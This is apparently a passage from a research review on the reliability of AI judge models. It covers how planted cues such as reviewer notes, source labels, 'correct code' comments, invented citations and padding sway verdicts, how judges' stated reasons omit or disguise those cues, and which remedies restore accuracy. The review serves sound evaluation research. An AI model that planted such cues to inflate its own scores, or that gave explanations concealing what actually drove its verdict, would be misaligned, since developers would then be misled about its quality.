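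The favourable note about reviewers unexpectedly lowered the score. Xu and colleagues placed such notes inside the response being scored, so the judge may have marked the response down because the remark was out of place. Responses with the favourable note still scored 1.10 points higher than those with the unfavourable one. If any remark about reviewers lowers the score by about one point, its content would then move the score by about half a point in either direction. The experiment did not include a neutral remark, which would have tested this.

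The published prompt templates have a slot for the answer but none for the question. If the judges' prompts left out the questions, the judges had unusually weak evidence, and the notes may have influenced their verdicts more than they would in an ordinary prompt.

None of these studies tested the effect of preference training directly, by giving the same cued items to a judge before and after that training.

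### When it is rational to use a cue

Using a cue isn't always a mistake. Experts do write better answers on average, so a judge that favours an expert's answer may be reasoning well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows when this is true. For a note attached to candidate A:

odds that A is right, given the text and the note = odds given the text alone × P(note | A is right, text) / P(note | A is wrong, text).

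The note adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, just as in the simple model. A judge that shifts towards one answer because of the note may therefore be following Bayes' rule, depending on whether the size of the shift matches the note's reliability.

Suppose an expert wrote one candidate in every pair, a note says so, and that candidate is right 73% of the time. The ratio of right to wrong is 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7, and its natural logarithm is about 1, so the note should pull the judge one unit toward that candidate. This pull raises the accuracy of a judge that was 60% accurate without the note to about 68%. Now suppose an experimenter attaches the note to right and wrong candidates equally often. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the note should have no effect. If the same judge still applies a pull of one unit, its accuracy falls to about 58%. The judge cannot distinguish these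 two situations from a single prompt.

The formula also depends on what the judge has already determined from the text. In the notebook example, once the judge has checked that the items cost $15, the claim that an expert wrote $13.50 gives no further evidence about whether that answer is correct. Expert authorship predicts quality in general, but it adds little when the judge can assess quality directly.

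Even a reliable cue can defeat the purpose of using a judge. In the example with experts, a developer could reach 73% accuracy without a judge by always choosing the expert's candidate, compared with the judge's 68%. People usually add a judge because they want a separate assessment of the text. If reviewers have voted for B and the judge follows their vote, counting its verdict alongside theirs counts the same opinion twice. In an independent assessment, the cue should not affect the verdict, however good the reviewers are. Using the cue is rational only if it is reliable and the task is to predict quality from all available information.

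Xu and colleagues tried to rule out the rational explanation with human raters. For each of four cues, three graduate students compared 250 answers with versions of the same answers that carried the cue. The students' average ratings of overall quality were between 2.96 and 2.99, where 3 meant equal. The researchers conclude that the judge models overreacted to the cues.

But the students saw both versions together and could see that the answer was the same, while the judges scored one version at a time. People who saw only one version might also have given it a lower score because of a bad review. In CoBBLEr, human raters sided with a false majority statistic more often than with an irrelevant remark. The students' ratings show that the cues did not make the answers worse, but we can't tell from them whether people would have ignored the cues.

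### Changing scores from inside the model

At each layer, a language model represents each position in the text as a list of numbers, with 4,096 numbers per list in Llama-3.1-8B. Xu and colleagues recorded the list at the last position before the score and compared versions of the same answer with and without a cue. From pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points, they calculated a direction for each cue, which is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list. They found such directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. The directions differed between cues and became clearer in later layers.

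A pattern can accompany biased scores without causing them, so the researchers tested for causation by replacing the list h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. Adding the direction to a clean answer should have the same effect as the cue, and subtracting it from a cued answer should undo that effect. The table shows the best results for Llama-3.1-8B. A shift is the average number of points scores must move to turn one set into the other.

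| Unfavourable cue | Shift from the cue's text | Shift from adding the direction | Shift from a random direction | Share of the cue's effect removed by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disliked it | 1.66 | 3.43 | 0.31 | 61% |
| "Citation needed" marks | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.21 | 62% |
| Raw AI output | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.18 | 52% |

Intervening on the direction moved scores both up and down, while a random change of the same size had little effect. The shifts were larger than those from real cues because the researchers searched for the intervention strength that had the greatest effect while keeping the output usable. They claim that the direction is sufficient to change scores, but they don't claim that cues act only through it.

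The directions may also partly represent low scores in general, since the researchers derived them from answers whose scores had changed. As a check, they replaced each direction with the direction for another cue. The shift for the note about reviewers fell from 3.43 to 1.38, which was still more than four times the random result. The effect therefore seems partly specific to the cue and partly shared across cues.

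These experiments cannot distinguish between the three explanations, because rational use of a note, obedience to the prompt and a learned preference could all produce a direction of this kind. But they do provide evidence that the note about reviewers did not affect every score equally. If it had lowered them all by the same amount, the answers would have kept their order. The rank correlation between scores with and without the note was only 0.51, so some answers must have lost much more than others.

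A cue can also change a model's internal signals without changing its score. A classifier using these signals could tell clean from cued answers with an AUC of about 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it worked even when the score had not changed. Predicting which scores would fall was harder, with an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks that the researchers had not used to find the directions.

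Findings about one mechanism may not carry over to other prompts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work on attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions in the text. Some heads appeared to favour the prompt and others the model's stored knowledge, but they could switch roles after a slight change in how strongly the prompt conflicted with that knowledge.

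### What a judge's stated reasons can show

When Xu and colleagues changed a score by adding a direction, the prompt contained no cue. The judge gave only a number in these tests, but if it had explained the new score, it could have pointed only to the unchanged answer. Asking for reasoning before the score is not a dependable safeguard. With strict scoring instructions, unfavourable cues lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 0.35 points when it reasoned first and by 0.36 when it did not.

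In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (May 2026), Tapwal, Kumar and Maple asked five small open models to compare 1,000 pairs of summaries and explain each choice in two to four sentences. In most tests, the same model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. Since there was usually no right choice, the study measures how cues affect verdicts and explanations, not accuracy.

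In one paper, padding one summary with redundant text raised its share of the verdicts by 4 to 11 points, depending on the judge. Between 30% and 55% of the judges' explanations used language that matched the padding. A more assertive tone had a similar effect on verdicts, and 48% to 67% of the explanations used language that matched it. These results fit the idea that judges learn to value surface features. The paper suggests that judges then describe length as "detail" and confidence as "precision". It does not report how often the explanations used such language before the summaries were changed, so it is unclear how much of that language the padding or tone produced.

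The results for source labels are harder to interpret. Without labels, the judges chose summary 1 in 46% to 55% of pairs. They chose it in 75% to 100% when the labels attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to a traditional program, and the range was the same after the researchers swapped the labels. Judges that followed the meaning of the labels should have reversed their preference after the swap, so the presence of labels seems to have mattered more than their meaning.

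Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed substantially when labels appeared, even when the verdict stayed the same. They give an average change of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). By their formula, most pairs of explanations would then be closer to opposite than to unrelated, which is implausible for two accounts of the same verdict on the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, a measure the paper also defines. The explanations may still have changed, but the size of the change is uncertain.

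In another test, the judges gave a verdict with the wrong labels and then received the correct ones. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Mistral-7B changed 76%, although it had chosen summary 1 in every pair when given either set of labels on its own. The labels alone therefore cannot explain its reversals. It may have changed its verdicts just because it was asked to reconsider, whatever reasons it had first given.

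An example from Zhao and colleagues shows that a judge can give reasonable-looking explanations for opposite verdicts. Qwen3-4B first rejected the correct program, saying it checked only 1,000 possible answers and might miss the best one. When the prompt included a note that the program's author had provided step-by-step reasoning, the judge chose the program and praised its efficiency. Both times the judge gave reasons about the code, and it never mentioned the note. The note may not have caused the reversal, since this was one pair and the judge's verdicts sometimes changed even when the prompt stayed the same.

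A judge's stated reason can therefore mislead developers in two ways. It may omit the cue, as most judges' reasons did with labels about dates, or it may present the cue's effect as a legitimate judgment of quality. Developers can still use the reason by testing it. If a judge praises an answer for its detail, they can remove the redundant sentences and see whether the verdict changes.

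## Experiments on restoring accuracy

A developer who suspects that a cue is misleading a judge can delete the cue, change the judging procedure, change the instructions, retrain the judge or add other judges. A good remedy restores the correct verdicts lost when a cue favours the wrong candidate, without reducing accuracy when the cue favours the right one or is absent. Many trials test only whether the lost verdicts are restored, because their cues always favour the wrong candidate.

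### Deleting the cue

Deleting the cue is the only remedy that works equally well for every judge, however easily the cue sways it. Deletion restores the clean prompt, so the judge's verdicts return to what they were without the cue, apart from ordinary noise. It adds no cost per verdict, but it can't raise accuracy above the judge's accuracy on the clean prompt.

Prompt writers can remove author names, earlier scores, reviewers' opinions and statements about consequences, because a judge can check a total or a program without them. Such material can also enter a prompt unnoticed. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) used judge models to score written answers about short clips and compared the results with average human scores. An audit then found that the judging prompt contained the human average for each clip, which raised the judges' scores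 and made the comparison partly circular.

The benefit of hiding model names varies with the subject. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) used seven judge models and 58 questions, and found that revealing which model had written an answer made a negligible difference on factual questions but a significant one on geopolitically sensitive questions. A developer can measure the effect by judging the same answers with and without names, as *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) does.

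A judge may still recognise an author by style when the name is removed. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B was given only the title and abstract of a scientific paper and picked the true author from five candidates 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human readers and 20% for random choice. Those authors were scientists, not language models, but the result shows that the text itself can contain clues to who wrote it.

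Deleting a cue is often impossible when it is part of the candidate answer. A developer can strip the comments from a program without changing what it does, but removing a confident tone, unnecessary length or an invented citation means rewriting the answer. This may change the answer's quality, as happened when a rewrite for JudgeBiasBench turned a poor reply into a useful guide. A citation may also be genuine, in which case the judge should see it.

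### Judging in both orders

Judging each pair twice, with the candidates swapped, counters the order effect but not other cues. For example, a note that praises one candidate still praises it after the swap. The procedure doubles the number of judgments, and its measured benefit depends on how the benchmark treats ties.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers in both orders, and each pair has one right answer. It chooses the right answer in both orders on 70 pairs, the wrong one in both orders on 15, and changes its verdict with the order on the other 15. With a single random order, it would get about 77 or 78 pairs right. If changed verdicts count as ties, accuracy over all 100 pairs falls to 70%, although 82% of the 85 decided verdicts are right.

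Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran the swap as part of a comparison of nine set-ups, including a plain prompt, on five judges from four providers. The experiments date from April to June 2025. Two of the tests had gold labels: 400 pairs from MT-Bench, labelled by human preference, and 200 from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. The paper gives results per judge for the plain prompt and four alternatives:

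- **Both orders.** The judge sees each pair twice, and a changed verdict becomes a tie.
- **Rubric.** The judge scores five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, before its verdict.
- **Reasoning.** The judge analyses the answers step by step before its verdict.
- **Combined.** The judge uses the rubric and the reasoning together, in both orders.

The first table shows agreement with the human labels on MT-Bench under the plain prompt, and the change in percentage points under each alternative.

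| Judge, MT-Bench | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | +0.8 | +2.0 | +7.2 | +11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | +4.7 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | +3.0 | +2.2 | +1.0 | +4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | +1.5 | −1.0 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.5 |

The second gives the same comparison on LLMBar.

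| Judge, LLMBar | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | −4.0 | 0.0 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | −1.5 | +2.0 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | −6.5 | −8.0 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | −11.1 | −1.5 | +3.0 | −8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | −7.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |

Using both orders raised every judge's accuracy a little on MT-Bench and lowered it on LLMBar. Ties explain much of the difference. On MT-Bench, 24% of the gold labels are ties, but with the plain prompt every judge except Claude declared a tie on only 3% or 4% of pairs. Using both orders raised those judges' tie rates to between 13% and 21%, and some of the new ties matched the gold label. On LLMBar, a tie is always wrong, so the losses there mostly show how often a correct verdict depended on the order, not that the judges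 became worse at comparing answers. A developer who can send tied pairs to a person may still prefer using both orders.

### Scoring candidates singly

A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, so a difference in tone may stand out less. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using answers from MT-Bench and four open-weight judges. They first recorded which answer in each pair a judge preferred. Then o3-mini rewrote the other answer to be more assertive, wordy or flattering, with instructions not to change the facts or correct errors. The table shows how often the judge switched to the rewritten answer, averaged over the three changes.

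| Judge | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% |

On average, about 35% of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% of pointwise ones. The larger judges were no more consistent than the smaller ones. Tripathi and colleagues did not repeat the judgments on unaltered answers, so both figures include some noise. The study also lacked gold labels, so it cannot show how many of the changes were errors.

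In their second experiment, each of 400 prompts set three formatting requirements, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, and a program checked whether the answers met them. When two answers met all three requirements but one was more assertive, wordy or flattering, pointwise judges gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time. Pairwise judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although their prompt offered that option. When an answer broke one or two requirements and the researchers made it more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, while pointwise accuracy stayed about the same.

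Pointwise scoring has a low flip rate, but it can also miss real differences between candidates when they are small. It also doesn't protect against cues that shift the score itself. When Kapetanovic and colleagues added earlier scores to their prompts, most of their judges gave lower scores, even though all of the judges scored one answer at a time.

### Changing the instructions

Soumik's tables show that a prompt that helps one judge may not help another. The combined prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. Both gains remain significant after correction for the 20 comparisons in the table. Claude's gain from reasoning alone remains significant after correction in only one of the paper's two statistical tests. No prompt clearly helped GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro on MT-Bench, where the sample of 400 is too small to reliably detect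 changes below about 4 or 5 points.

On LLMBar, the combined prompt lowered Llama's accuracy by 13 points, while reasoning alone raised Claude's by 13 points and lowered no judge's accuracy. Reasoning needs one call per pair, although the judge writes more text. The combined prompt needs two calls and costs about $0.001 per judgment for Flash and $0.015 for Claude.

A judge can reach higher agreement without becoming less biased. Soumik also gave the judges 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, so the right verdict was a tie. The next table shows the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, in percentage points.

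| Judge | Plain prompt | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 | +46 | +56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | +40 | +32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +32 | +36 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +26 | +28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +6 | +14 |

The combined prompt moved four of the five judges towards the padded answer, including the three whose agreement on MT-Bench rose most. With only fifty pairs, the smaller changes are uncertain, but GPT-4o went from almost neutral to clearly preferring padding. The results for formatting were mixed. Reasoning reduced Claude's preference for formatted text over plain prose from 68 to 49 points, but the combined prompt raised it to 73.

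Telling a model to be fair can also increase its bias. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, James Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, describes tests in which models chose between two options of equal merit. When the options were labelled (A) and (B), telling the models to avoid position bias increased their preference for the second option by more than 5 percentage points. In one set-up where choices had been more balanced, models given the instruction chose option A only 26.6% of the time. The instruction had different effects with other labels. Padolsey therefore recommends testing anti-bias instructions like any other part of the prompt.

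Yin and colleagues had more success with specific warnings. Before the judgment, they told the judge which bias to guard against, such as a preference for answers with citations. In a separate trial, they asked the judge to criticise its first verdict for that bias and then decide again, which takes extra calls to the model. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| What favoured the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6: warning | Self-critique | gpt-oss-120b: warning | Self-critique | Gemma 4 26B: warning | Self-critique |
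|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | +11.8 | +5.6 | +11.6 | +11.2 | +23.8 | +14.6 |
| Assertive wording | 0.0 | +0.4 | +3.6 | +3.8 | +3.6 | +3.4 |
| Elaborate formatting | −0.8 | +0.8 | −0.6 | +2.0 | −0.4 | +4.4 |
| Greater length | +1.2 | +4.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 | −1.0 | +15.2 |
| A majority claim | +1.4 | +2.0 | +0.6 | +4.4 | +5.6 | +6.0 |
| Positive tone | +4.4 | +3.4 | −0.2 | +3.2 | +2.3 | +3.6 |
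| Same verdict in both orders | −1.8 | +4.4 | +3.9 | −1.8 | +2.7 | +4.1 |

Self-critique improved 20 of the 21 results, while the warning improved 13 and worsened 7. The warning worked better against invented citations, where it corrected 62 of Claude's 106 errors and self-critique corrected 28. When self-critique failed, the judge typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still called its first verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

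These gains depend partly on knowing the cue in advance. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to look for "any systematic bias" without naming one, its accuracy rose by 2.0 points on the citation test and 0.8 on the length test, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 when the prompt named the bias. Listing all seven biases recovered most of the difference on those two tests, but accuracy with the majority claim fell one point below its level with the standard prompt.

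The trial also cannot detect over-correction. In the citation test, only wrong answers carried citations, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100%. The same problem affects the tests of assertive wording and formatting. The experimenters would need to put citations on right answers as well to show that a warning restores accuracy rather than merely reversing the cue's effect.

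### Training the judge

Zhou and colleagues trained judges to resist the cues in JudgeBiasBench. They started with questions that each had a better and a worse answer. For style and identity cues, they had GPT-4o write additional wrong answers that displayed the cue prominently. GPT-4o then checked that the better answer was still better, which removed 11.9% of the new material. For majority claims, "wait" remarks and answer order, they changed the prompt or the order of the answers.

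The judge that writes verdicts, built on Qwen2.5-7B, was first trained on GPT-4o's explanations, 100 for each type of cue. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.5 if the reply was badly formatted.

For the reward models, the researchers used contrastive learning, which compares the better answer with several worse ones at once. If s⁺ is the score of the better answer, sᵢ the score of each worse answer and τ a constant, set here to 0.5, the quantity to minimise is

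loss = −ln [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ/τ))].

Suppose the better answer scores 2, an ordinary wrong answer scores 1 and a wrong answer with an invented citation scores 2. The loss is 0.76. If the answer with the citation scores 1 instead, the loss drops to 0.24, so training pushes the model to give that answer a lower score.

| Judge | Training | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues | Bias sensitivity rate |
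|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, writes verdicts | None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| | Same method, no cue examples | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| | With cue examples | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B reward model | Ordinary | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| | Contrastive, with cue examples | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model | Ordinary | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
| | Contrastive, with cue examples | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

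The cue examples mattered more than the contrastive method. For the Qwen reward model, adding them to ordinary training lowered the bias sensitivity rate from 33.3% to 14.4%, while switching to contrastive learning without them lowered it only to 30.4%.

All three judges trained on cue examples were more accurate with the cues than without them, unlike any of the 18 judges in the original comparison. The cues in the benchmark always favour the worse answer, so the trained judges may have learned to treat a cue as a sign of a wrong answer. Such a judge would do badly when a good answer is confident or well formatted. Zhou and colleagues did not test cues that favour the right answer.

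Adding cue examples to the training data also lowered the verdict-writing judge's agreement with the gold labels on other benchmarks, from 53.4% to 49.7% on JudgeBench and from 61.8% to 59.3% on RM-Bench. Using a larger share of cue examples did not make the judge more resistant to cues, and it reduced agreement on a third benchmark, RMB, from 60.7% to 53.2%.

Little is known about whether such gains carry over to new types of cue. Zhou and colleagues trained and tested on the same 12 types. The nearest evidence comes from Yin and colleagues, who tested a separate critic model, RBD-8B, trained to detect bias from order, length, majority claims and tone. Of three types outside its training, it improved all three judges' accuracy on one, invented citations, but across the other two it lowered accuracy in five of six results and left one unchanged. It also made all three judges less consistent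 when the order changed, although order was one of its training types. Gemma, for example, gave the same verdict in both orders on 83.7% of pairs without the critic and 60.4% with it. Training on a cue therefore does not guarantee a benefit for that cue with a new judge.

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge based on Qwen3-VL-8B in three stages. The judge learned first to apply written criteria, then to prefer verdicts that did not depend on order, length or formatting, and finally to give compatible results when scoring answers singly and in pairs. Agreement with human labels on one test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the second stage, which targeted bias, agreement still reached 75.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on that stage.

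FairJudge's single and paired verdicts agreed 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6% for the original model, but they still contradicted each other in about a third of cases. Yang and colleagues do not report accuracy for each cue, so their results cannot show which biases the training reduced or whether it helped with unfamiliar ones.

### Using several judges

A panel that decides by majority helps most when different cues mislead its members. In an invented example, three judges are each right 80% of the time without a cue, and an opposed cue lowers a susceptible judge to 40%. If their errors are otherwise independent, the majority verdict has these accuracies:

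| Effect of the cue | Accuracy of each judge | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 80%, 80% | 89.6% |
| Misleads one judge | 40%, 80%, 80% | 76.8% |
| Misleads all three | 40%, 40%, 40% | 35.2% |

The three-judge panel's majority vote prevents most of the resulting errors when only one judge follows the cue. When all three follow it, the majority is wrong more often than any single judge.

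Real judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.39, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that both judges err on exactly the same items. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes for k judges:

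k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Even a very large panel with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). The nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and 67.5% for the average one, so a panel is still useful to a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. On two further datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Agreement was also weaker evidence than it looked, since about 9% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong.

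Kohli added no cues, so the correlation describes ordinary errors, including some on items where people also disagreed. Cues could make the judges' errors overlap more or less. In JudgeBiasBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more susceptible than o4-mini to a majority claim and much less susceptible to length, so the two have partly different weaknesses. But all three judges that Yin and colleagues tested were least accurate with invented citations. A panel of those three would offer little protection against an answer with a false reference, even though they come from three companies.

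## What a misled judge does to the results built on it

Developers usually combine thousands of a judge's verdicts into a pass rate, a ranking or a training signal. A cue that changes some of the verdicts also changes these results, by an amount that depends on which errors the cue causes and which systems it affects.

### From single verdicts to a pass rate

Let p be the share of a system's answers that are truly good, s the share of good answers that the judge passes, and t the share of bad answers that it fails. The reported pass rate r counts good answers that the judge passes and bad answers that it passes by mistake:

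r = ps + (1 − p)(1 − t).

If the true pass rate is p = 0.70, and the judge passes a share s = 0.9 of good answers and fails a share t = 0.8 of bad ones, the measured pass rate is 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. This is close to the true rate only because the errors nearly cancel, with 7 good answers wrongly failed and 6 bad ones wrongly passed out of every 100. For a system with a true pass rate of 30%, the same judge would give a measured pass rate of 41%.

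Suppose a cue, such as a note calling every answer "refined", makes the judge more lenient towards bad answers, so that t falls to 0.6. The reported rate rises to 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75, although the system has not improved. The same formula works for pairwise judging if p is the share of comparisons the system should win.

### Why the standard correction can fail

If a developer knows s and t, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for screening tests in 1978 recovers the true rate:

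estimated p = (r + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

Without the cue, the formula gives (0.69 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.70, which is correct. With the cue, a developer who still uses the old s and t gets (0.75 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.79. The overestimate grows from 5 points in the raw figure to 9 in the corrected one because the formula also divides the cue's effect by 0.7.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction because it still works when the share of good answers differs between the labelled cases and the real ones. It does require s and t to be the same in both, which they consider reasonable because evaluators normally use the same judge and prompting strategy throughout. A cue that appears only in the real prompts breaks this assumption, so values of s and t measured on clean prompts cannot be relied on to correct results from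 prompts that contain cues.

The table shows how large the error could be with real judges. It applies the accuracies that Moon and colleagues measured on computer programs to an imagined system that truly passes 70% of the time. The correction uses each judge's accuracy without comments.

| Comment in every program | GPT-4o: reported | GPT-4o: corrected | Llama-3.1-70B: reported | Llama-3.1-70B: corrected |
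|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 70% | 43% | 70% |
| "Correct code" | 80% | 87% | 69% | 150% |
| Wrong description | 50% | 22% | 21% | −1% |

GPT-4o's reported pass rate of 87% is plausible, so it would not alert a developer that something was wrong. The comment "correct code" also slightly raised Llama's average accuracy over right and wrong programs, from 66% to 68%, while adding 25 points to the reported pass rate.

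Researchers already use the correction in large studies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of review items and applied those rates to 65,704 pairs. The paper notes that this assumes the error rates are constant across the full set.

The correction is also less precise than it looks. In the example, with 100 good and 100 bad labelled answers and unlimited answers for the judge to grade, the 95% margin of error is about ±7 points. Having people grade 200 random answers from the system, with no judge, would give about ±6 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues made this comparison on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between models, and found that none of seven judges was accurate enough to beat human grading alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

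### When a ranking survives

A wrong pass rate matters less if the developer only wants to know which system is better. Suppose a second system has a true pass rate of 74%, and the same judge grades both.

| Which prompts contain the cue | 70% system reports | 74% system reports | Reported lead of the better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither system's | 0.690 | 0.718 | +2.8 points |
| Both systems' | 0.750 | 0.770 | +2.0 points |
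| Only the 70% system's | 0.750 | 0.718 | −3.2 points |

When s and t are the same for both systems, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by s + t − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. J is 0.7 without the cue and 0.5 with it. The reported gap still favors the better system as long as J is above zero, but a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. For the gap to exceed the 95% margin of error, an evaluation would need about 970 answers from each system if the judge made no errors, about 2,000 if it judged without the cue, and about 3,500 if it judged with the cue.

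Even a fairly weak cue can reverse the ranking if it is attached to only one system. In the example, the weaker system ties with the stronger one once the judge passes 29% of the weaker system's bad answers instead of 20%. Correcting both figures with the clean error rates increases the weaker system's mistaken lead from 3.2 to 4.6 points.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) gives a formula for this error when an evaluator compares two versions of an agent. If D is the true difference between the versions and δ is the change in the reported rate that comes from the judge treating the new version differently, then

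error in the reported difference = δ − (1 − J)D.

If the 70% system is the new version, D is −4 points, δ is +6 and J is 0.7, so the error is 6 + 1.2 = 7.2 points. The reported difference is then +3.2 points, when the true difference is −4. When two versions are nearly equal, D is small and almost all of the error comes from δ. Different treatment by the judge therefore does the most damage in the close comparisons developers make when deciding whether to release an update.

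*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal of this kind without planting any cue. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw verdicts | One correction for both models | Separate human labels for each model |
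|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error larger. The method in the last column starts from human labels of each model's own answers and uses the judge's verdicts to refine the estimate. It put the right model ahead in biology but overstated that model's lead. In mathematics, the models were practically tied, but the raw verdicts and the shared correction both showed one clearly ahead.

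Other evaluations kept their rankings when a change affected every system. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, replacing the judge changed the systems' pass rates because some judges were stricter, but the ranking was stable across judges.

However, developers can't assume that a cue shared by all the systems being compared will affect their scores equally. The same note may sway a judge more when it grades a system whose errors are hard to spot. A system may also introduce its own cue by writing longer or more confident answers than the others. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that a judge's calibration can fail for this reason even when every system gets the same prompts. It recommends testing the calibration for each system and making no claim about a system's absolute quality where the calibration fails.

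### Evidence from actual evaluations

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured s and t for 14 judges from 2024 and 2025. Each model wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. For more than a quarter of the invalid items, none of the 14 judges flagged the feedback as invalid.

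Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so accuracy could be high despite this weakness. A judge that approved 96% of valid feedback (s = 0.96) and rejected 25% of invalid feedback (t = 0.25) would be right 91% of the time and would report a pass rate of 94%, close to the true 92.5%. A judge that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time. The first judge's J is only 0.21, so it would still report a 90% pass rate for a system whose true rate was 70%. Across the six labelled models, the share of valid feedback ranged from 86.5% to 95.4%, and this judge would shrink that gap from 8.9 points to 1.9.

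Judges could also be too strict. The largest error on any labelled model was an underestimate of 17.6 points, when a judge estimated 75.2% for a model whose true figure was 92.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any judge, but passed only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share. Jain and colleagues estimated each judge's error rates from five labelled models and used them to predict the sixth model's figure to within 1.2 points. This method assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same for a new model, and the study did not test it on prompts with new cues.

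A judge's verdicts can also be noisy. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. The judges scored answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The five scores failed to explain 26% of the variation in overall verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B and 71% to 90% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

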